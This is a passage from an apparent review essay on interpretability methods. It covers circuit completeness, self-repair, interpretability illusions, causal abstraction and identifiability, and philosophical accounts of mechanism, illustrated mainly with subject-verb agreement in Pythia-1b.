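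Three of these heads, the "name movers", copy the answer to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. They called the eight most influential replacements backup name movers. A circuit could leave these out and still be faithful, so they added two requirements. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model, C the circuit, and K any set of heads in the circuit. The circuit is complete if

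|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every K. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage. In the toy model, a circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful under mean ablation, since z stays at 2. But if K is A itself, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the full model still scores 2 because it has B.

Minimality guards against including idle parts. For each component v, there must be some K for which removing v as well makes a large difference:

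|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

In the toy model, the circuit containing both heads passes. A seems idle at first, but removing it after B lowers z from 2 to 0.

The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test every K. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or all heads of one type, their circuit looked complete. But when they searched for the sets whose removal made the circuit and the full model differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. Every head passed the minimality test, though some had an effect of only 1 per cent.

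Completeness also depends on how much of the model a researcher measures the circuit against. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1b is nearly complete relative to its main route, but less complete relative to the whole model, where other parts also carry some of the signal.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in models trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, another made up for part of the loss.

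Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right word, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has then repaired the other 0.3. They found such repair for many late heads in models from several families, including Pythia-1b. It was usually partial, but it varied greatly from one word to the next and sometimes exceeded the original loss. Perhaps 30 per cent of it came from normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Removing a head's output often shrinks the residual stream, and the rescaling then amplifies what remains.

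L13 H7 may therefore contribute more to agreement than its necessity of 67 per cent suggests. We do not know how much more, because Rushing and Nanda did not study agreement.

They also doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. On their account no backup switches on. Some later components oppose the main signal all the time, and ablation merely removes what they were opposing. To test this, they changed the signal by degrees instead of deleting it. They worked with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false, and found that a later component's contribution E followed a straight line:

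E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for the signal from the opposite kind of statement. "Own" is the component's contribution when the signal is neutral. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, meaning it opposes the answer more as the signal grows. A component that switched on only after damage would give a flat line followed by a bend. Of 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small's circuit for names, seven of the ten heads tested fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights.

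Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold elsewhere. Still, their account suggests a role for the five neurons in Pythia-1b that weaken agreement. If these neurons weaken agreement less when L13 H7 is ablated, the ablation would understate how much that head contributes.

Whichever explanation is right, testing components only in an intact model is a poor way to find backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares each head's behaviour before and after removing the three name mover heads. Each method is scored by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Ablating heads one at a time scored 0.603, and the comparison scored 0.941.

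### Selectivity and generalisation

A component is selective if changing it affects the grammatical property under study and leaves other abilities alone. Testing for this helps rule out general damage, but mild general damage can look selective when tasks differ in difficulty. If a model barely manages agreement with attractors but recalls capital cities easily, such damage may disrupt only agreement. Finding another component with the reverse effect, or comparing equally difficult tasks, reduces this risk. A component can also fail the test despite containing a selective mechanism. L13 H7 has room for signals other than number, so ablating the whole head might do widespread harm even if its number direction is perfectly selective.

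Generalisation means that the component has the same effect in sentences that were not used to find it. The Pythia-1b circuit does well with new words. Its sufficiency is 82 per cent for new subject nouns and 85 per cent for new verbs, close to the original 83 per cent. But new words in an old template are an easy test, because a mechanism that depends on the template would also pass. The researchers discovered the circuit's failure after "often" only because they changed the kind of word before the verb.

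### Can patching a direction create an effect?

Distributed alignment search trains a direction until patching along it changes the model's output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along such a direction can change the output even if the model does not normally use that direction. They called this an interpretability illusion.

A vector of three numbers is enough to show how it happens. Both x₁ and x₃ are +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, while x₂ is always 0. The logit difference between "are" and "is" is

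z = x₃ + 2x₂

The model therefore uses x₃ to choose the verb. x₁ is disconnected from the output, and x₂ is dormant, meaning that it would affect the verb if it changed, but it never does. Now take the direction a = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out x₃. The plural vector is (1, 0, 1) and the singular one is (−1, 0, −1). Patching the plural vector along a with the singular vector's value subtracts 1 from both x₁ and x₂, giving (0, −1, 1), so z = 1 − 2 = −1. The model switches to the singular verb, as it would if the subject had changed. This happens because the patch copies information from x₁, which has no effect on the output, into x₂, which can change the verb.

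Makelov and colleagues reported cases of this illusion in the name task and in factual recall. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that the definition of the illusion also covers explanations that researchers would rightly accept. They attribute the reported cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Both sides can be partly right, because the arithmetic shows that the illusion is possible but not how often it occurs.

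The dispute bears on the one-dimensional channel in L13 H7. That direction carried nearly all of the head's effect and the other 255 dimensions carried none, but this does not establish that the head uses only that direction. The three-number example gives the same pattern, since the misleading direction scores 100 per cent on both measures and everything at right angles to it scores zero. A better check is to split the direction into the part that later components respond to and the part they ignore, then patch only the first. In the example, this has no effect because x₂ is the same for singular and plural subjects.

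This doubt applies less to the direction that Ferrando and Costa-jussà found in Gemma 2B. They used principal component analysis, which picks out directions along which a head's normal outputs vary, and those outputs hardly vary along a dormant direction.

### Matching an algorithm

A more demanding test starts from a stated algorithm. Geiger and colleagues developed the idea for neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). For agreement, a simple algorithm has three variables:

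- S, the subject's number
- M, the stored number, which copies S
- V, the verb form: "are" if M is plural, "is" if M is singular

A researcher assigns each variable to something in the network. S might be the activations of certain neurons at "keys", M a direction in L13 H7 at the last word, and V whichever verb has the higher probability. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the variables and on their counterparts always lead to the same result. For the stored number, this means that for every base input b and source input s,

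V(b, with M taken from s) = Verb(b, with M's component taken from s)

The left side comes from the algorithm and the right side from running the network. With "The keys to the cabinet" as the base, the algorithm predicts:

| Intervention | Predicted verb |
|---|---|
| Take M from "The key to the cabinet" | is |
| Take M from "The keys to the cabinets" | are |
| Take S from "The key to the cabinet" but keep M as it was | are |

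Changing the subject's number (S) while holding the stored number (M) fixed tests whether the subject affects the verb through M. If the verb still changes, the network has another route from subject to verb.

Pythia-1b matches this algorithm only in part. Patching L13 H7 alone moved the average agreement gap from 3.48 to −1.25, according to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. The model then favors the other verb on average, as the algorithm predicts. But changing the subject moves the gap to −3.48, so part of the signal must bypass the head. A score that counted only which verb the model favored would not show this shortfall.

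A proposed algorithm is more credible if it predicts a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 small picks the name that has not been repeated. If so, it should make more mistakes when the text repeats both names. Adding a second mention of the right name made the model rank the wrong one higher in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding another mention of the wrong name had no such effect (0.4 per cent). Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

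The agreement algorithm has a more basic weakness, which is that it takes the subject's number as given. Working out which noun is the subject is the grammatical part of the task, and the algorithm hides it inside S. (Whether a match with an algorithm proves much at all is also in dispute.)

### Subject number or a shortcut?

A model could store a number that usually equals the subject's number but comes from a cruder rule, such as copying the nearest noun. The two can be told apart only in sentences where they give different verbs:

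| Opening | Agree with subject | Nearest noun | First noun | First noun not after a preposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is | are | are |
| At the office, the guards near the doctor | are | is | is | are |
| The guard said that the doctors near the desk | are | is | is | is |

The results from Pythia-1b show that it doesn't choose the verb by matching it to the nearest noun. The two sentences in each test pair differ only in the subject, so a model that did this would choose the same verb for both and get every pair wrong. Pythia-1b gets nearly all the pairs right. The nearest noun can't explain the effect of patching the circuit either, because it is the same in both sentences.

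A better shortcut is to agree with the first noun, which is the subject in most of the test sentences. But the circuit still works, with a sufficiency of 85 per cent, when a phrase such as "At the office" comes before the subject. "Office" is singular in both sentences of a pair, so the signal must come from a later noun.

The tests don't rule out the last rule in the table, because in every template that *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* uses, the subject is the first noun that does not follow a preposition. The 80 sentences from WikiText don't rule it out either, because they all begin with "The" and the subject noun. Pythia-1b may well choose a verb that agrees with "doctors" in sentences like "The guard said that the doctors near the desk", but these tests do not show that its circuit does.

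Even a signal that follows the right noun might reflect how many things the noun refers to rather than its grammatical number. The circuit might be responding to the presence of more than one guard, for example. Nouns such as "scissors", which takes a plural verb even for a single object, and "furniture", which takes a singular verb even for many, would distinguish between the two.

No set of test sentences can rule out every shortcut that could explain a component's behavior. But the evidence that the component represents a grammatical property gets stronger each time it tracks that property in sentences where a shortcut would predict something different. The evidence is stronger still if the network also has parts that track the structure that determines the property.

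### Subjects and objects in garden-path sentences

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2025) looked for such parts using garden-path sentences, which at first suggest one structure and then turn out to have another. Most readers of "After the politician signed the bill" take "the bill" as the object of "signed" and expect a comma. If the next word is "was", "the bill" must instead be the subject of a new clause. "The guitarist knew the song" is similarly ambiguous, since it can end there or continue with "was too long".

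Their main dataset had 24 sentences of each of three types, though they dropped one type after the first experiment because both continuations were improbable. They also wrote two unambiguous versions of each sentence. For example, replacing "signed" with "rejected" forces "the bill" to be an object, while replacing it with "arrived" prevents "the bill" from being one. Pythia-70m's predictions shifted in the right direction in each case. For the ambiguous versions, the model gave the comma the higher probability after "signed the bill" but gave "was" the higher probability after "knew the song".

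Hanna and Mueller then used sparse autoencoders to find features that affect this preference. They found 65 for sentences like the one about the politician and 155 for those like the one about the guitarist. They labelled each feature by hand, using texts in which it was active. Most features in the early layers respond to single words. Later layers contain features for subjects, objects and the ends of subordinate clauses. One of these is active wherever a subordinate clause could end, given the words so far.

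To check the labels, they switched off the object features at "bill", set the subject features to a high value there, and moved the end-of-clause signal back to "signed". Pythia-70m then gave "was" a higher probability than a comma. The opposite intervention made a full stop the more likely continuation after "knew the song". Changing the same number of random features had no effect. Both results held on nearly 8,000 further sentences of each type. The features therefore pass tests of selectivity and generalisation, and their labels correctly predict the direction of the effect.

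The mechanism as a whole does less well. Some influential features had no clear interpretation, and others responded to words like "the", which are not evidence for either structure. The two circuits had a faithfulness of 3.48 for the politician type and 0.20 for the guitarist type, whereas a complete account would have about 1. Hanna and Mueller say that a circuit needs many hundreds of features to get close to 1 in Pythia-70m and over a thousand in Gemma-2-2b, too many to label by hand.

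Some of the interventions were also crude. In Gemma-2-2b, they raised the probability of a full stop after "knew the song" from 0.000005 to 0.004, while the probability of "was" fell to one in a billion. This reversed the model's preference between the two, but Hanna and Mueller acknowledge that other continuations had probably become more likely than either.

In ambiguous sentences, features for both readings were active at once, so the model does not seem to select a single structure. The subject features help it predict the next word, but it doesn't seem to use the same features later to answer questions about who did what. Gemma-2-2b could answer questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled", with 71 to 83 per cent accuracy on the two main types. But the features behind its answers overlapped with the earlier ones by at most 0.2 per cent, and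 many of them simply promoted "Yes" or "No". Changing the earlier features had little effect on the answers.

### From "contributes to" to "implements the rule for"

The tests support claims of different strengths. Each claim below requires more than the one before it:

1. "Contributes to agreement." Ablating the component lowers accuracy more than ablating comparable components does. The agreement units that Kryvosheieva and colleagues found meet this standard in most of their models.
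2. "Controls agreement." Changing the component's activation switches the verb in sentences that played no part in the search. L13 H7 does this, and the subject and object features in Pythia-70m do the equivalent for garden-path sentences.
3. "Is the mechanism for agreement." A circuit containing the component is complete and minimal, including any backups, and works across sentence types. The Pythia-1b circuit comes close on its main route, but other routes exist and it accounts for less than half of the effect after an adverb.
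4. "Represents the subject's number." The signal follows the subject wherever a rival cue points elsewhere. In Pythia-1b, the signal has passed against the nearest noun and the first noun, but not against the first noun outside a prepositional phrase.
5. "Implements the rule for agreement." Every step of a stated algorithm, including the one that identifies the subject, has a counterpart in the network, and interventions match in all the constructions the rule covers. None of the agreement circuits described so far meets this standard, because they begin at a noun that the researchers had already picked out as the subject.

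## Can rival accounts of the mechanism fit the same evidence?

Even if a circuit for agreement passed every test, including a match with an algorithm that works out which noun is the subject, a different circuit or algorithm might pass the same tests. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to explanations of neural networks, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standards for accepting it.

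### Counting the accounts of one small network

To find out whether current standards do this, Méloux and colleagues trained a network small enough that they could check every candidate account. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and was trained to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. More than one combination of simpler logical steps produces XOR, such as "x or y, but not both" and "x without y, or y without x". A full account of the network has to include the steps it takes and the neurons that carry them out.

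They first tried every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with everything else deleted. They then listed the ways of reading each circuit's neurons as logical steps, and found 45,543 in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for computing XOR and looking for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithm's variables under intervention. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

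A pair of neurons with invented activations shows how two readings can fit the same network. The output is neuron 1 minus neuron 2, and anything above 0.5 counts as 1:

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If neuron 1 counts as "on" above 0.5 and neuron 2 above 1, neuron 1 computes "or", neuron 2 computes "and", and the output is "or, but not and". If the cut-offs are 1.5 and 0.1 instead, neuron 1 computes "and" while neuron 2 computes "or". Both readings fit all four inputs.

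An intervention distinguishes the two readings of neuron 1. If we give the network the inputs 0 and 1 but set neuron 1 to the value it has for 1 and 1, the output becomes 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, so the answer is still 1. This is what we would expect if neuron 1 computes "or", because "or" is true of both pairs of inputs. If it computed "and", the answer should have changed to 0.

The 45,543 readings had to fit only the activations that ordinary inputs produce, so interventions would probably rule out many of them. A completeness test would also reduce the number of circuits from 85 by rejecting any that omit a redundant route. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they had already passed intervention tests. They also differ in location, since each algorithm matched several groups of neurons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under intervention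 does not by itself show where in the network each variable is represented.

The number of accounts grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the neurons per hidden layer from two to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation. Training a network on several logical functions at once did reduce the number, up to about four functions. Fewer accounts may therefore fit a language model, which has to learn much more than a network that computes only XOR, but nobody can search a language model exhaustively to check.

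*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in their random start. All six models were at least 98.9 per cent accurate on the task with Mary and John, but GPT-2 small needed three heads to reach the study's threshold and the others needed two. Equally accurate models can therefore have different circuits. Within each of the five models, however, only one pair of the 144 heads reached the threshold. The smallest sufficient set of heads can be unique, at least for one task and one threshold, though researchers could still disagree about what those heads compute.

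### Matching a network to any algorithm

To compare a network with an algorithm, a researcher needs a map from activations to the algorithm's variables. In the agreement studies, this map picks out a few neurons or a direction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs that task. The proof rests on fairly mild assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations and that at every layer some activation vector leads to each possible output.

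An algorithm for subject-verb agreement could, absurdly, store a code instead of the subject's number: 1 for plural nouns with an odd number of letters and singular nouns with an even number, and 0 for all others. To choose the verb, it would count the subject's letters again and decode. It would get every ordinary sentence right, as would an algorithm that stores number, but interventions should distinguish the two. "Doctors" is plural and has seven letters, so its code is 1. Copying that code into "The keys", whose subject has four letters, would make the first algorithm decode it as singular and output "is". The same intervention on the algorithm that stores number would leave the output as "are", because both subjects are plural.

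An unrestricted map can make the network match the absurd algorithm. Since every input has its own activation vector, the map can put the code in one slot and everything else about the sentence in another. Patching then combines the code from "The doctors" with the rest of "The keys". That combination never arises naturally, so the map can act as a lookup table of the algorithm's answers and translate the combination into any unused vector that makes the model output "is".

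Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. Their proof does not establish whether training would find such a map, but their experiments show that it can. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the same task of choosing between two names. The algorithm stored whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. Flexible maps achieved a perfect match even with untrained models, whose weights were random. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training, but a sufficiently complex map matched it almost perfectly at every step. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly tracked the model's performance on the task.

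Testing on new sentences rules out some of these false matches, but how many depends on how new the sentences are. The map that Sutter and colleagues trained worked on unseen sentences when the names in them were familiar from training, but it failed when the names were different.

A more direct remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to think that a model encodes the feature linearly. But there is growing evidence that networks encode some features nonlinearly, and for those features the restriction would exclude the true account along with the false ones. Researchers have no agreed way to decide how much added complexity in the map a better match justifies.

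Linear maps can also create false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) made up a rule that makes the verb singular after a masculine subject and plural after a feminine one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Pythia-1b does not follow this rule, but they found a linear map under which copying the subject's gender from one sentence to another changed the verb's number.

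Suppose a model represents each subject as a pair of numbers (g, n). The first, g, is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and the model chooses a plural verb whenever the second, n, is above zero. "The man" is (−1, −1) and "The woman" is (1, −1), so both get singular verbs. A linear map can read the sum g + n and apply any change to n alone. The sum is 2 higher for "The woman", so patching that sum into "The man" raises n from −1 to 1, and the verb becomes plural. The map has connected g, which distinguishes the two subjects, to n, which controls the verb, although the model itself never connects them.

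Distributed alignment search usually reads and writes along the same direction, which limits the problem. In this example, it could raise n by at most 1, to the boundary between singular and plural. In Pythia-1b, too, the usual form of the method had weaker and less consistent effects. *Parasite Features* proves that this form can still produce false matches, but only under stricter conditions.

The same paper offers a way to detect them. The researchers moved activations around the plane the map had picked out and recorded how the model's output changed at each point. For real number agreement, sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region that produces plural verbs, and sentences with singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs. For the gender rule, the direction that separated masculine from feminine subjects was at right angles to the direction that changed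 the verb. This evidence favours one account over the other, although both had passed the patching test.

The gender rule was implausible from the start. A second case is more worrying because the false match was with a sensible algorithm. Researchers had suggested that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers by storing whether to carry the one. *Parasite Features* found a linear map that controlled the answer as this algorithm predicts, but its geometry resembled that of the gender rule. The model hardly relied on the map's plane, since removing it from the activations lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent.

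### Editing facts in the wrong place

Research on factual knowledge had already shown that a successful intervention can be a poor guide to location. Causal tracing, an early method for finding where a model stores a fact, adds noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". It then restores the activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns:

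tracing effect = (P_restored − P_noised) / (P_original − P_noised)

A related method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP block to make a model output a chosen false answer. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best where the tracing effect is largest.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a layer's tracing effect for a fact predicts how well editing that layer changes the fact. They used 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. At layer 6, where the editing method ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

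Part of the reason is that average editing success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. Success at so many layers is also a reason not to treat a successful edit as evidence that a fact is stored where the edit was made. Hase and colleagues did find a relation between tracing results and editing success when they made the editing task resemble tracing, by training the model to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject. Even then, the choice of layer predicted editing success much better than tracing did.

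Later studies have mostly supported the warning. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that the best possible edits at randomly chosen locations can work as well as retraining the full model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) got a mixed result with models that fill in masked words over several steps. Tracing and editing success were strongly correlated across layers in LLaDA (0.98), but much less so in Dream (0.33). Tracing may also be unstable. In a few examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), rewording a prompt about the Eiffel Tower changed where tracing located the fact, from layer 16 to layer 12 or layer 20.

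How far this problem carries over to grammar depends on the intervention. An edit is optimised to produce the desired output, and so is a direction found by distributed alignment search. Patching the whole of head L13 H7 in Pythia-1b involves no such optimisation, so the problem affects the evidence for that head less than the evidence for a trained direction.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Nobody knows the correct account of a language model's mechanism, so proposed accounts can't be checked against it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It ran early home computers, and a nearly identical chip ran the Atari games console. A simulation reproduces the state of each of the chip's 3,510 transistors while the chip starts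 up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

The researchers disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game. By the logic of ablation, a transistor required only for Donkey Kong would be classed as specific to that game.

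This causal finding is real and repeatable, but it is badly misleading, because the transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that one game needs and another does not. An engineer would explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits that carry it out, for instance by adding the contents of two registers (small stores for numbers). The engineer can also say how each module's output depends on its input, and how gates and transistors make up the module. The ablation results fit both this explanation and the claim that certain transistors are specific to one game, and they do not show which is right.

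Jonas and Kording blame the choice of behaviours as much as the method. A game uses many functions at once, and they expect that they would have learned more from ablation if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Studies of agreement come closer to isolating one operation because they use minimal pairs. But the problem remains, since the filler-gap heads in Pythia-1b also affected several other constructions.

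### Hypotheses from linguistics

A researcher can also limit the candidates before looking inside the model. Salhan and Voudouris (2025), in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose allowing only maps that fit a known linguistic rule and treating that rule as a hypothesis about what happens inside the model. In one of their examples, a Turkish sound rule changes "n" to "ŋ" (the sound at the end of "sing") before "g", so sen + ge gives "seŋge" while sen + de gives "sende". If a model has a feature for this rule, switching it off should produce "senge", and switching it on in the wrong place should produce "seŋde".

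These are only predictions, but they show that a linguistic rule can make the hypothesis easier to refute, because it lets us predict exactly which wrong form an intervention should produce. It would also exclude both the gender rule and the letter-counting code, since no description of English contains either.

A plausible hypothesis can still produce a false match, as two-digit addition shows. The constraint may also exclude too much, because a model need not divide grammar as linguists do. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared Russian constructions in Gemma-3-4B, the units grouped by inflection more than by agreement. A search that allowed only maps for textbook agreement rules might have missed this.

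### Simplicity, unification and other virtues

When two accounts fit the data, scientists often choose the simpler one, or the one that explains more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, try to make these preferences precise for neural networks. They begin with a real dispute in which two teams proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model on the same task, and both explanations appeared valid.

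One of their virtues is unification, the power to connect observations that would otherwise seem unrelated. For two observations x₁ and x₂, the underlying comparison is

log [P(x₁, x₂) / (P(x₁) · P(x₂))]

where each probability assumes that the explanation is true. Take two findings about Pythia-1b: the agreement circuit works with prepositional phrases, and it works with relative clauses. Suppose an account with one shared mechanism gives each finding a probability of 0.5 and the two together 0.45. Its score is ln (0.45 / 0.25), or about 0.59. An account with a separate mechanism for each construction treats the findings as independent, so it gives the pair a probability of 0.25 and scores zero. (The probabilities are invented.) The shared account also makes a prediction that the other doesn't, namely that activations from one construction should control the verb in the other. They do.

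Ayonrinde and Jaburi also prefer explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that small changes would make them worse. They score an explanation by its log accuracy minus its complexity. The agreement circuit accounts for less than half of the effect after "often", and a defender could add "except after adverbs". That would improve the fit but make the explanation more complex. The proposal that the last eight neurons work only immediately after a noun phrase is better, because it predicts failures in untested sentences.

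Simplicity is of limited help in choosing between rival accounts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three ways to measure it (the number of things in an explanation, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it) and warn that different measures may rank explanations differently. The direction in L13 H7 counts as one thing and the ten neurons at the subject count as ten, but writing down the direction takes 256 numbers, while ten labels are enough to list the neurons. Training also doesn't always produce a simple mechanism. Pythia-1b was already almost perfect at agreement while its circuit was still large and diffuse, so it would have been wrong to assume at that stage that the smallest account must be the true one.

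Perhaps no one needs a unique account. Méloux and colleagues note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same results. Someone who only wants to switch a model's verbs from singular to plural can use any account that predicts the effect of the switch. Someone who wants to know whether the model makes verbs agree with the subject or with the first noun outside a prepositional phrase has to choose between accounts, but an experiment can decide because these two predict different results for some sentences. Experiments cannot separate accounts that make the same predictions for every sentence and every intervention. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this difficulty for grammars that generate the same sentences.

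## When does finding a part amount to a mechanistic explanation?

Suppose experiments had ruled out every account of agreement in Pythia-1b except one, on which head 7 in layer 13 (L13 H7) gives the verb its number. Someone who accepted this account would know only where agreement happens, and could still want to know how the model produces it. Philosophers of science have asked what else an explanation requires. They were mostly thinking of cells and brains, but their standards apply fairly directly to neural networks.

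### Parts, activities and organisation

In 2000 the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver proposed a definition of mechanism that much later work starts from. They define a mechanism as entities (its parts) and activities (what the parts do), organised so that they are "productive of regular changes from start or set-up to finish or termination conditions". Bechtel, in *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*, objects that this suggests a fixed sequence of steps, whereas in the brain later stages send as many connections back as earlier ones send forward. The objection has less force for a transformer, because its later layers cannot affect its earlier ones while it computes one prediction.

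*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) applies the same account to language models. It distinguishes explaining a phenomenon from merely redescribing it, and warns against the "Re-description Fallacy". In principle, someone could write out a whole model as one mathematical function. The function would give the model's output for every input, but it would not help anyone understand why the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet".

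To find a mechanism, researchers have to divide the system up. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described how biologists do this in their 1993 book *Discovering Complexity*. Ylikoski's *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* summarises and defends their account. Structural decomposition divides the system into parts, and functional decomposition divides its task into simpler operations. Localisation, in their sense, is the hypothesis that a certain part carries out a certain operation. Most of the experiments described so far are not enough to support such a hypothesis, because they show that a behaviour depends on a part but not which operation the part performs.

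Functional decomposition can also stand alone. In the 1970s the philosopher Robert Cummins argued that we explain a capacity by analysing it into simpler capacities that produce it when exercised in the right order. We can understand how a factory makes cars by learning what each station on the assembly line does, without knowing how the workers' muscles work. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* begins with an analysis of this kind, which divides agreement into storing the subject's number, carrying it to the verb and making the matching form available. But the analysis applies equally well to an LSTM, so we cannot learn from it how Pythia-1b does these things.

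Craver later distinguished mechanism sketches from full accounts, which helps in judging circuits. A sketch has gaps, which its author may have covered with words such as "encodes" or "processes" that name a job without describing how any part does it. A full account would describe all the parts, activities and organisation that matter to the phenomenon, and nothing else. Real explanations usually fall between the two.

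The other distinction is between the components of a mechanism and things that merely accompany it. Craver's criterion, mutual manipulability, is that a part belongs to the mechanism for a phenomenon if changing the part changes the phenomenon and changing the phenomenon changes the part. One of the neurons at the subject in Pythia-1b, for example, meets the second condition because its activation rises when a singular noun becomes plural. To show that it meets the first, a researcher has to alter the neuron and see the verb change. Altering a set of neurons that includes this one does change the verb, but that result doesn't establish how much this neuron contributes.

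Some features meet only half of Craver's criterion. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* reports that Pythia-70m marks plural nouns with more features than affect the verb. The extra features respond to the noun's number, but altering them doesn't change the choice of verb. A probe might decode number from them perfectly, yet by Craver's criterion they aren't part of the mechanism for agreement. Components that weaken agreement can still be part of it. The five late neurons in Pythia-1b that do so qualify because they respond to the subject's number and ablating them strengthens the right verb.

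### From one place to several operations

Around 1800 the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall claimed that the mind has 27 faculties, including verbal memory and destructiveness, and that each has its own organ on the surface of the brain. He thought he could measure these organs from the shape of the skull. He was wrong about skulls, but hypotheses that assign each faculty to one place outlasted phrenology. Bechtel and Richardson call this direct localisation.

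In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca linked the loss of articulate speech to damage in a region at the front of the left side of the brain, which made that region look like the seat of spoken language. In 1874 Carl Wernicke linked a different language disorder to damage in a region further back. His patients spoke fluently but used the wrong words and had trouble understanding others. A single seat of language could not account for both disorders, so Wernicke divided the ability into operations, roughly storing the sounds of words and producing the movements of speech, and assigned them to different regions connected by a pathway. This let him predict a third disorder, caused by damage to the pathway alone, which he could not have done from the claim that language sits in Broca's region.

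Wernicke's proposal is a simple example of complex localisation, which divides a task into operations until each can be assigned to a part. Direct localisation explains much less, even when it is correct. Ylikoski, following Bechtel and Richardson, says that it shows what produces an effect but not how. If one region did produce speech, we would still have to ask how it does so, which is our original question on a smaller scale. Finding a single "grammar head" in a language model would leave the same question open.

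In his abstract, Ylikoski states that a failed direct localisation is more informative than a successful one, but in the paper itself he says only that it "might be". He argues that researchers should start with a simple hypothesis because it can go wrong in only a few ways. If it fails, finding out why tells them something about how the system is organised. A complicated hypothesis can fail for so many reasons that researchers learn little from its failure.

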